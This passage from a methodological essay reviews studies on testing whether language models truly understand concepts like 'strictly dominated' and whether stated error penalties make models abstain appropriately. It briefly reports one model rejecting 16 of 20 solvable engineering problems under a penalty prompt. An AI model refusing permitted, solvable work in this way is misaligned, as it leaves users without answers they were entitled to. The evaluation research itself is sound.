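Mancoridis and colleagues found models that could define concepts but then misapplied them. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which is why a teacher can conclude from a few exam answers that a student understands a concept. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a teacher needs few questions to find the mistake.

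To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible examples and definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* $S$ is a minimal set of strings such that

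$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

So a person who answers the whole keystone set correctly must have the correct interpretation, but a model might not, because its interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. If the model's interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ but differs elsewhere, Mancoridis and colleagues call each string where they differ a *potemkin*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways.

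Suppose people misread "strictly dominated" only by counting ties as losses or by comparing totals. The table where Up gives 4 and 2 and Down gives 3 and 2 catches both mistakes, since each leads to YES and the right answer is NO. That single table is then a keystone set. But a model that answers NO to every question also passes. A teacher can ignore this possibility because nobody understands the phrase that way, but someone testing a model has to guard against it.

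For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers checked how well it could classify, generate and edit examples. They reported these "potemkin rates":

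| Task | Reported rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate on that task. Guessing between two answers gives a wrong answer half the time, so after doubling, guessing scores 1 and a perfect performance scores 0. This is a reasonable way to compare a model with chance, but 0.55 is easy to misread as the share of wrong answers, which would mean that the models did worse than guessing.

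The other two rates were not doubled, so halving them would also be a mistake. An appendix to the study explains that the doubling puts classification on the same scale as the other tasks, and the detailed results support this. Each model gave one response for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's rate for generating examples was 0.78, or seven failures out of nine. A doubled rate of 0.78 would mean three and a half failures, which is impossible. The models therefore made errors less often when classifying examples than when producing or editing them, although the reported rates give the opposite impression.

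The game theory results are the most relevant to the worked example, though the study's entry for "strict dominance" describes a strategy that is always better than the others, which is closer to "strictly dominant". Economics PhD students wrote five true and five false examples of each concept. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of them and Qwen2-VL about 27%. Generating examples was much harder, and Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time. But some prompts required much more than understanding the concept, such as building a three-by-three table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model could understand the concept and still fail at this.

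A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may have no stable idea of it. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance. A model that always counts ties as losses would be wrong but consistent, because it would write tables with ties and later accept them.

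The researchers doubled these *incoherence* scores too, so the overall score of 0.22 means that models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in only 1.5%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, which means its judgements contradicted its own earlier output in 52% of cases, about as often as random guesses would.

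In a further experiment, a model graded its own answers to questions it had written. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model may also fail to notice its own errors. But an arithmetic error or a badly worded question can also produce a disagreement, so the figure could overstate how often models misunderstand concepts.

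### Would people do better?

The potemkin study's biggest gap is its lack of a human error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, and support this with selected examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. But students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them. If many students who can define strict dominance still misjudge tables with ties, then defining it doesn't reliably show that a person understands it, and a model's error on the same tables would not be a potemkin by the study's own criteria.

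The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They simulated larger keystone sets, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions without a mistake. The larger sets helped only modestly. However, ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 60% of the time.

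These criticisms affect the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, but not the simpler finding that the models often misapplied concepts they had just defined correctly. That finding is enough reason not to accept a correct definition as proof that a model can use a term.

### Newer models and grid puzzles

There seems to be no published rerun of these word tests on models from 2026. The closest work is *PotARCin*, by Beger and colleagues, which applies the same design to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and normally then applies it to one new grid. *PotARCin* adds five tasks: write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards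 from an output to a possible input.

The five models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles in the normal way. They passed all five of the added tasks on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly written ones. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that passes each of five independent tasks 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning settings. The results still show that a correct output grid is weak evidence that a model can use the rule in other ways.

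Beger and colleagues also report that models' answers contradicted rules the models had correctly written as programs. When the program was correct on the puzzle's own examples but the model made a mistake on another task, the model's answer matched the program in only 21.1% of cases on the public puzzles. Low agreement is almost guaranteed here, because a wrong answer can match the program only if the program is also wrong about that case. The figure doesn't measure how often a model with a correct program makes such mistakes.

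The hardest near misses were wrong answers that people had given. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these human errors, but only 3% of the pairs that matched an input with another example's output. Someone testing "strictly dominated" could therefore collect near misses from students' exam papers. The mix of valid and invalid items also affects how to interpret scores. About 71% of the pairs that models had to judge were invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have passed 16% of the new puzzles on that task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19% and MiniMax M2.5 passed 14%, which is little evidence that either could tell valid pairs from invalid ones.

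Repeating one task may expose nearly as many failures as trying different tasks, though it can't show which uses of a rule are difficult for a model. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed in full, trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single task five times. Without the task of producing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

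Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked at repetition more closely. They generated 1,600 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "order", and gave models ten test grids for each puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Impossible puzzles can't explain most of the failures, because the researchers had checked by hand that three example pairs were enough to identify each rule, and for 68.88% of puzzles, at least one model solved all ten grids.

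The failure rates probably don't apply to words. A puzzle gives the model three examples of an unfamiliar rule, and some errors occur because the model has settled on the wrong rule. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model on 24 examples of each rule instead of three, its accuracy rose from about 18% to 77%. By contrast, a model has probably seen the definition of strict dominance many times, and a tester can also put it in the prompt. But the finding that one correct answer is a poor guide to the next nine does apply to words, so a tester should use many tables for each type of question and report how often the model gets all of them right as well as its average score.

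### Controlling for memorised items and phrases

Even a long test is of little use if the model has seen the answers, and developers have trained some recent models on ARC's public puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested averaged 54.39% on an older set of puzzles, public since 2023, and 31.18% on the new ones. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, they display the results of counting in a less familiar way.

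Newly drawn payoff tables avoid this problem for "strictly dominated", provided the tester keeps them private and avoids the payoff patterns of famous games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and cooperating is strictly dominated. A model might recognise the pattern and recall this without comparing any payoffs.

A model tested on new tables can still rely on familiar phrases about dominance. Inventing a word is one way to control for this. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) started from sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where the task is to decide whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators. It replaced "feared" with "plested" and told the model that "to plest" means to be scared of something or want to avoid it.

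The best model they tested, Google's PaLM, scored 78.6% on one set of these sentences, compared with 95.6% on the originals. Ten human volunteers averaged 91.7% with the invented words. When the researchers left out the definition, PaLM scored 52%, about the same as guessing, so it must have been using the definition. The scores are for models from 2022 and are now less interesting than the method.

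This method can fail if a model recognises the definition of "fear" and puts the old word back, and the same could happen with strict dominance under a new name. The tester can prevent this by inventing a rule that has no established name. Call a strategy "torved" if some other strategy pays at least 3 more against every move by the opponent. If Up pays 9 against Left and 5 against Right, while Down pays 6 and 3, Down is strictly dominated but not torved, because Up pays only 2 more against Right. A model that treats "torved" as another word for "strictly dominated" will wrongly call Down torved.

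An invented word tests whether a model can apply a definition it has just read, but not what the model takes "strictly dominated" to mean, so the tester also needs questions with the real term, some with a definition and some without. If the model succeeds only when the prompt includes the definition, it can probably apply the rule but doesn't reliably connect it to the term. If it succeeds with the real term but fails with similar invented terms, it may be relying on familiar phrases.

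As another control, the tester can change the wording or the language by renaming the rows, describing the payoffs in a story, or asking the question in German or French. None of this changes the right answer, so a model that depends on a stock English phrase should do worse. It might also do worse because it is weaker in the other language, which the tester can check by asking simple questions about the same payoffs in that language. Translation won't expose a model that just looks for the smallest number, because the numbers stay the same. Adding a constant to one column, as in the earlier pair of tables, is a better way to detect that shortcut.

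### Getting the labels right

For strict dominance by a single strategy, a program only has to subtract Down's payoffs from Up's and check that every difference is positive. Mixtures need a little more work. To find out whether a mixture of the other strategies $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ dominates strategy $s$, the program looks for probabilities $p_i$ that make the smallest advantage $\varepsilon$ as large as possible:

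$$\max_{p,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i\,u(s_i,t) \ge u(s,t) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is above zero, $s$ is strictly dominated. For C in the three-row table, an equal mixture of A and B gives $\varepsilon = 1$. When C's payoffs are 3 and 3, the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is $-1$.

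Programs can also be wrong. Beger and colleagues found that some existing programs for ARC puzzles implemented a rule that was close to the intended one but different. They kept only programs that gave the right output on the original examples, on about 250 stored pairs per puzzle and on 50 new ones. Anyone testing a model on strict dominance should at least run the program on tables with ties, where writing $\ge$ instead of $>$ would change the label.

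For most words, the labels have to come from people. In the potemkin study, three psychologists judged whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the label. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with these labels 41% of the time, compared with its 9% error rate on game theory. The biases may be harder for the model, or the labels may be less reliable. To separate these explanations, a tester needs to know how often the psychologists agreed with each other.

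Automatic changes to an example can also leave its label in doubt. One standard definition in the software study describes "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. Ejaz and colleagues deleted "in a primary element" and labelled the result false. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition and supplied the missing detail in its explanation, as many engineers might. A tester can discard disputed items, but the test will then cover only the clearer uses of the term. Disputed cases are often the important ones for a word like "harm", so it may be better to keep them and compare the model's ratings with the spread of human ratings.

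### How much do 20 correct answers show?

Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a model that understands "strictly dominated" gets 98% of items right, a model with a shortcut gets 70% right, and the answers are independent. Twenty correct answers then favour understanding over the shortcut by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.70}\right)^{20} \approx 840.$$

Now suppose all 20 items are near misses, some with the answer YES and some with the answer NO, and that the shortcut does no better than chance on them. The factor becomes

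$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.50}\right)^{20} \approx 700{,}000.$$

The tester would need 40 of the easier items to get evidence this strong. If the model gets 19 of 20 easier items right instead of all 20, the factor falls from about 840 to about 40, because a model that understands the term would rarely make a mistake.

The final odds depend on the starting odds. A tester who first thought the shortcut ten times as likely as understanding should end up with odds of about 84 to 1 in favour of understanding after 20 correct answers on the easier items. The calculation also assumes that each item is a separate trial. Twenty copies of one table with different row names would give little more evidence than one table.

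The factors don't apply to every shortcut. If a shortcut gives the right answer on all 20 items, a perfect score slightly favours it, by about 3 to 2, because a model that is 98% reliable would make at least one mistake in a third of such tests. The rule from the discussion of Kripke, which changes once payoffs reach 1,000, is a shortcut of this kind on any test with smaller payoffs, however many tables the test contains.

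## Setting the penalty and checking that the model responds to it

A penalty for errors discourages guessing only if the model can decline to answer and the penalty is large enough to make declining the better choice.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and abstention, such as the reply "I don't know", earns nothing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

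$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This is above zero when $p > L/(1+L)$. The break-even value is the *confidence threshold*, $t$. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A tester who wants answers only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right should therefore deduct 3 points for an error. At exactly 75%, the average gain of 0.75 points and the average loss of 0.25 × 3 points cancel out. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9 points, and a 99% threshold needs a penalty of 99 points.

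On YES or NO questions, a penalty of 1 makes guessing only as good as abstaining, so the penalty has to be higher to make abstaining the better choice. With a penalty of 3, the smallest-number shortcut would also earn nothing on average, because it is 75% accurate on random tables.

If the prompt states both a threshold and a penalty, the two have to agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a prompt of this kind, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that the prompt pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, where the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point is two thirds. A model that is 70% sure of its answer should abstain under the stated threshold, but it would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering.

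The published version of the proposal uses a scale without penalties. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns $t$, so answering pays when $p > t$. They chose this scale because they think the incentive is easier to understand. A score $s$ on it converts to the penalty scale by

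$$s' = \frac{s-t}{1-t},$$

which turns 1, $t$ and 0 into 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$. The best decision is the same on both scales, but differences between models look smaller on the new one. At $t = 0.9$, a gap of 0.1 on the penalty scale becomes 0.01, and a model that abstains on every question scores 0.9.

Both versions put the scoring in the prompt, because a model can't adapt to rules it hasn't received. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, which earns no credit under plain accuracy. When the prompt stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

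### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models answer 100 YES or NO questions about strict dominance. Model A is right 95% of the time on 60 of them, which have two rows and no ties. The other 40 involve ties or a third row, and Model A can only guess on those. On average it gets 57 + 20 = 77 right. Model B is 77% sure of every answer and is right on 77% of them, so plain accuracy can't distinguish the two models.

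With a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3, A should abstain on the 40 questions where it would have to guess. On the other 60, it earns 57 points for right answers and loses 9 for three errors, which leaves 48 points, or 0.48 per question over all 100. B is just above the threshold on every question, so it should answer all of them. It earns 77 points and loses 69, which leaves 8 points, or 0.08 per question.

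| Threshold | Penalty | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.30 | 0 (abstains throughout) |

At a threshold of 0.5 the models tie, because A's guesses score zero on average, the same as abstaining. Higher thresholds reward A for separating the questions where it can apply the term reliably from those where it can only guess, which B can't do. Someone who relied on A could accept its answers on the 60 questions and give the other 40 to a game theorist, but with B they would have no indication of which answers to check.

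But a model can score high without this kind of knowledge. If it answered all 100 questions and got 95 right, it would earn 0.80 with a penalty of 3, more than A. A model with A's abilities that answered every question would earn 0.08, the same as B. So a low score doesn't show whether a model is unable to tell its guesses from its better answers, or can tell them apart and answers anyway.

Penalties can't make a model abstain when it is confident in a wrong answer. If it thinks "strictly dominated" includes ties, it may be 95% sure of its wrong answers on tables with ties, and a penalty of 9 still gives it no reason to abstain. It will lose a lot of points, but its abstentions won't reveal the misunderstanding.

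Large penalties also make the scores noisier. Each of B's answers is worth either 1 or −3, so over 100 independent questions its average score has a standard error of about 0.17. The gap of 0.40 between A and B is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. Telling such models apart reliably requires several hundred questions.

### Do incentives make people try harder?

The best-known evidence that incentives affect test scores comes from intelligence tests. *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of experiments that randomly offered some participants money or other rewards for doing well. Across 46 samples with about 2,000 participants, the rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations for people with below-average scores and 0.26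 for people with above-average scores. So a low score from someone who was offered no reward could easily be due to a lack of effort.

More recent experiments found a much smaller effect. Bates and Gignac (2022), in *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way*, offered money to randomly chosen adults in three experiments with 1,201 participants in total. The combined estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, about 2.5 IQ points, and none of the three results was statistically significant alone. The earlier analysis also included work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who later pleaded guilty to making false statements about federally funded research. The two estimates may differ partly because many of the earlier participants were children, who may try less hard on a dull test without a reward. Incentives probably help some people, but a tester shouldn't assume that an unpaid score is far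 below what the person can do.

Even the larger estimate would be weak evidence about models, which never receive the money. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised models tips or threatened them before difficult exam questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on accuracy. Some wordings raised or lowered accuracy on particular questions, but there was no way to know in advance which questions they would help. So there is little reason to expect that promising a model $1,000 will improve its answers about payoff tables.

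Incentives can also change how cautious people are. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess more on an exam when wrong answers lose no marks. Being more cautious takes no extra effort or ability, so a stated penalty could change which questions a model answers even if it never improves the answers. Experiments on tips don't test this, because they measure accuracy on questions that the models have to answer.

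### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Early results were discouraging. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025) gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The prompts allowed the models to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. A model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would lose about 9 points per question on average.

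A model might answer despite such a penalty because it is wrongly certain of being right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this by asking ten models to state their confidence and to choose whether to answer or abstain. Neither their stated confidence nor their abstention rate changed much as the penalty rose to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, but GPT-5-nano's choices at these penalties matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

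Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only when the model's stated confidence met it. This improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. They take this as a sign that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but failed to act on it. However, every model's average score at high penalties was still below zero, the score it would have received by abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano, for example, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. On these questions, most of the improvement could have come from abstaining more often, rather than from using stated confidence to choose which questions to answer.

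Kalai and colleagues' 2026 case study had more encouraging results. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At the two highest thresholds, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question. The newer models, the more obscure facts in SimpleQA or the promise of credit for abstaining might explain the difference from the earlier studies, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

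The same study also had each model answer twice independently and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With the scoring stated in the prompt, this raised the score of every model at every penalty. So the stated penalty alone didn't lead the models to choose when to answer as well as they could have with a second attempt.

### Does the penalty matter, or only the option to abstain?

A prompt that mentions penalties usually also permits the model to decline to answer, and this permission alone could increase abstention. Moon separated the two effects in 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

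Moon's prompts stated a threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and some also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding that instruction raised the average rate of abstention from 20% to 91%. But when Moon kept the instruction and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models hardly responded to the stakes.

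Abstention was already so high at the lowest threshold that it had little room to rise. But when Moon left out the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule calls for more abstention at higher thresholds. Four other models abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the line included, and their abstention also changed little, rising by at most 3.4 points.

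The wording had other effects that a tester could mistake for a response to the penalty. Without the "I abstain" line, abstention at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 9% when the prompt asked for a short reply to 35% under a paraphrase of the rule. When the prompt gave no threshold and just told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained 55% of the time. If a tester compared a prompt with no penalty to one that stated a penalty and named a reply for abstaining, the difference could come entirely from naming the reply.

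Moon also checked whether a model's decisions on the same question were consistent across thresholds. If the threshold doesn't affect a model's probability of being right, a model that declines a question at 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one broke it on 40%. The stated threshold might change how likely the model is to be right, or small changes in the prompt might shift its decisions at random. In either case, a model that breaks the rule isn't applying a fixed estimate of its chances.

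Models might fail because they have no good estimate to compare with the threshold. To test this, Moon gave them one. He showed each model its own answer, told it how likely that answer was to be right, stated the scoring rule, and asked whether it would answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They scored higher, at 0.182, when the prompt described a quiz question without showing the question or the answer. So at least some of them could make the comparison to a degree, but they rarely did so when the prompt included their own answer.

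### Are the abstentions on the right questions?

Even if a model abstains more when the penalty rises, it may be declining questions it would have got right. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a two-stage test to find out. The model first chooses whether to answer. If it abstains, a second prompt asks for its best guess, so the tester has an answer to every question and can see which ones the model was right to withhold. The researchers then calculate

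$$J = P(\text{abstains} \mid \text{its answer is wrong}) - P(\text{abstains} \mid \text{its answer is right}).$$

$J$ is 1 if a model abstains on all its errors and none of its right answers. It is 0 if the model's abstentions are unrelated to whether its answers are right, or if it abstains on everything. With a threshold of 0.75, model A in the earlier example withholds 20 of its 23 errors and 20 of its 77 right answers, so its $J$ is about 0.61.

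The tester needs this measure because the error rate alone doesn't show how many right answers a model withholds. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts. When they told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. With their own prompt, it answered 56% and got 35.5% of those wrong. The simpler prompt gave a lower error rate, but it also led the model to withhold more than half of its right answers, and $J$ was 0.345, compared with 0.444 for the researchers' prompt. Llama-3-8B answered almost nothing when given the simpler prompt.

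The researchers' prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. In general, if a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and abstaining earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta},$$

so here the threshold is 0.7. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues report that, of these parts, the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect. That seems to conflict with Moon's finding, since in the wording Moon used, $t$ is exactly that payoff. Moon suggests that the two results fit together if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything but much less to how much it earns.

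A tester can also have the model answer every question and then discard its less certain answers, which avoids relying on the model to choose when to answer. Zong and colleagues ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept as many as the model had given under their prompt. For GPT-5 mini, this gave a $J$ of 0.482, slightly higher than with their prompt. On average across three models, however, their prompt had the higher $J$.

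Moon tried a related method on the 12 checkpoints. Each model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was true or false. Moon used graded answers to convert the probability the model gave to "true" into an estimated probability that the answer was right, and kept only the answers whose estimate exceeded the threshold. This kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the same models had answered between 7% and 9% of questions at every threshold. The method did clearly better than that line at 0.5, but there was little difference at the higher thresholds. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method could do worse than abstaining on every question.

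Discarding answers in this way gives better control over errors, but the tester provides that control. The improvement doesn't show that a penalty in the prompt led the model to use the information it had.

### Confidence can drive abstention without the stakes doing so

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's decision to abstain is related to how sure it is, although the results so far might suggest otherwise. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions without letting it abstain, and recorded its confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence from the first round predicted which ones much better than their difficulty or topic did. It was equally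 likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. They calculated the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer and those where its preference was weaker. They then added this difference to its activations on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence.

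This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the direction the researchers changed may not represent confidence alone. They chose the two groups of questions by subtracting the model's probability of abstaining from its probability for the best answer. The difference between the groups could therefore include a general tendency to abstain, and adding or removing that tendency would itself change how often the model abstained. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence push to 53.7% with the high-confidence one.

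A model can use confidence and still apply the wrong threshold. In another part of the study, the researchers told models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage sure, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. They conclude that models use their confidence to follow such instructions. Although the instruction had some influence on GPT-4o, Moon notes that the model still abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 25%, so a model following that instruction should never have abstained.

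The wording of the prompt mattered here too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This was a sensible way to find a prompt that Gemma would follow, but a tester can't infer from the result how Gemma would respond to an ordinary prompt about penalties.

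### Do larger and newer models respond more?

Larger models may be better at applying a threshold when the prompt states the probability of being correct. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the stated probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the scale from 0 to 1, and Phi-4, which also has 14 billion weights, scored 0.31. However, this ability to compare two numbers in a prompt did not carry over to deciding which questions to answer. When the models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4, and by about one point for two models with 32 billion weights.

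Models from later in 2026 can react strongly to a prompt about penalties. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as finding the stresses in a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. One version of the prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". With this scoring in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 5 without it, and Claude Opus 5 also rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither model rejected any disk problem that had a solution. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the result for Opus 4.8 remained statistically significant.

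The same prompt made Claude Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of 20 beam problems that did have solutions, so a penalty can also make a model indiscriminately cautious. Yang and Wang used only one penalty and acknowledge that their prompt also encouraged models to decline. Their results could have the same explanation as the effect of Moon's "I abstain" line. Repeating the test with penalties of 1 and 99, and an otherwise identical prompt, would help show whether the models were responding to the size of the penalty. It would reveal little about Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol on these problems, because both had already rejected every impossible design when the prompt mentioned no penalty.

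A more direct question sometimes worked as well as a penalty. On a new set of problems, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when the prompt asked for a full solution. When the prompt asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 and accepted every design that was possible. Someone testing whether a model understands a term should therefore ask directly whether the term applies before concluding that the model needs a stronger incentive.

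### Checking a test of "strictly dominated"

A tester can find out whether a stated penalty affects a model by giving it the same tables several times and changing only the numbers in the scoring rule. Every version should offer the replies YES, NO and "I abstain", so that differences between versions can't come from mentioning abstention in only some of them. Penalties of 0, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.75 and 0.9. The tester should start a new conversation for each table, and repeat some prompts exactly to see how often the model's decisions change by chance.

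More abstention at higher penalties is a good sign, but a model can also be right to keep abstaining at the same rate. Model A in the earlier example is 95% likely to be right on 60 questions and 50% likely on the other 40. It should abstain on those 40 at thresholds of both 0.75 and 0.9, since none of its answers has a probability of being right between the two. To see A change its behaviour, the tester would have to include a penalty of 0, where it should answer everything, or raise the threshold above 0.95, where it should answer nothing. For an unfamiliar model, the tester should use tables of many levels of difficulty, from two rows with large differences to five rows with ties.

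Better still, the tester can work out which decisions ought to change. If the model's weights are public, its answer margin gives an estimate of its confidence. At a margin $m$ between YES and NO, the odds in favour of the preferred answer are $e^{|m|}$ to 1. Since the odds at the threshold are $t/(1-t)$, which is the penalty $L$, answering pays when

$$|m| > \ln L.$$

A penalty of 3 requires a margin of about 1.1, and a penalty of 9 requires about 2.2. So if the model uses this estimate, it should answer for a table with a margin of 1.5 when the penalty is 3 and abstain when the penalty is 9. For a table with a margin of 4, it should answer at both penalties.

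These figures assume that the model is right as often as its probabilities imply. Many models are overconfident, so the tester first has to compare the model's margins with its accuracy on a separate set of tables. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 to make its confidence match its accuracy on their questions. If the same correction applied to the payoff tables, a penalty of 3 would require a margin of about 4.5. If a model's weights aren't public, the tester can instead use its stated confidence or the consistency of its repeated answers, and correct them in a similar way.

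Suppose a model abstains on 10 tables when errors carry no penalty, 40 when the penalty is 3 points and 70 when it is 9. After the model has made its choices, the tester should ask for its best guess on every table where it abstained. If these guesses are wrong much more often than the answers it chose to give, the model is using some information about the limits of its understanding of the term. If the error rates are the same, the penalty has made the model abstain more often, but not on the tables it is more likely to get wrong.

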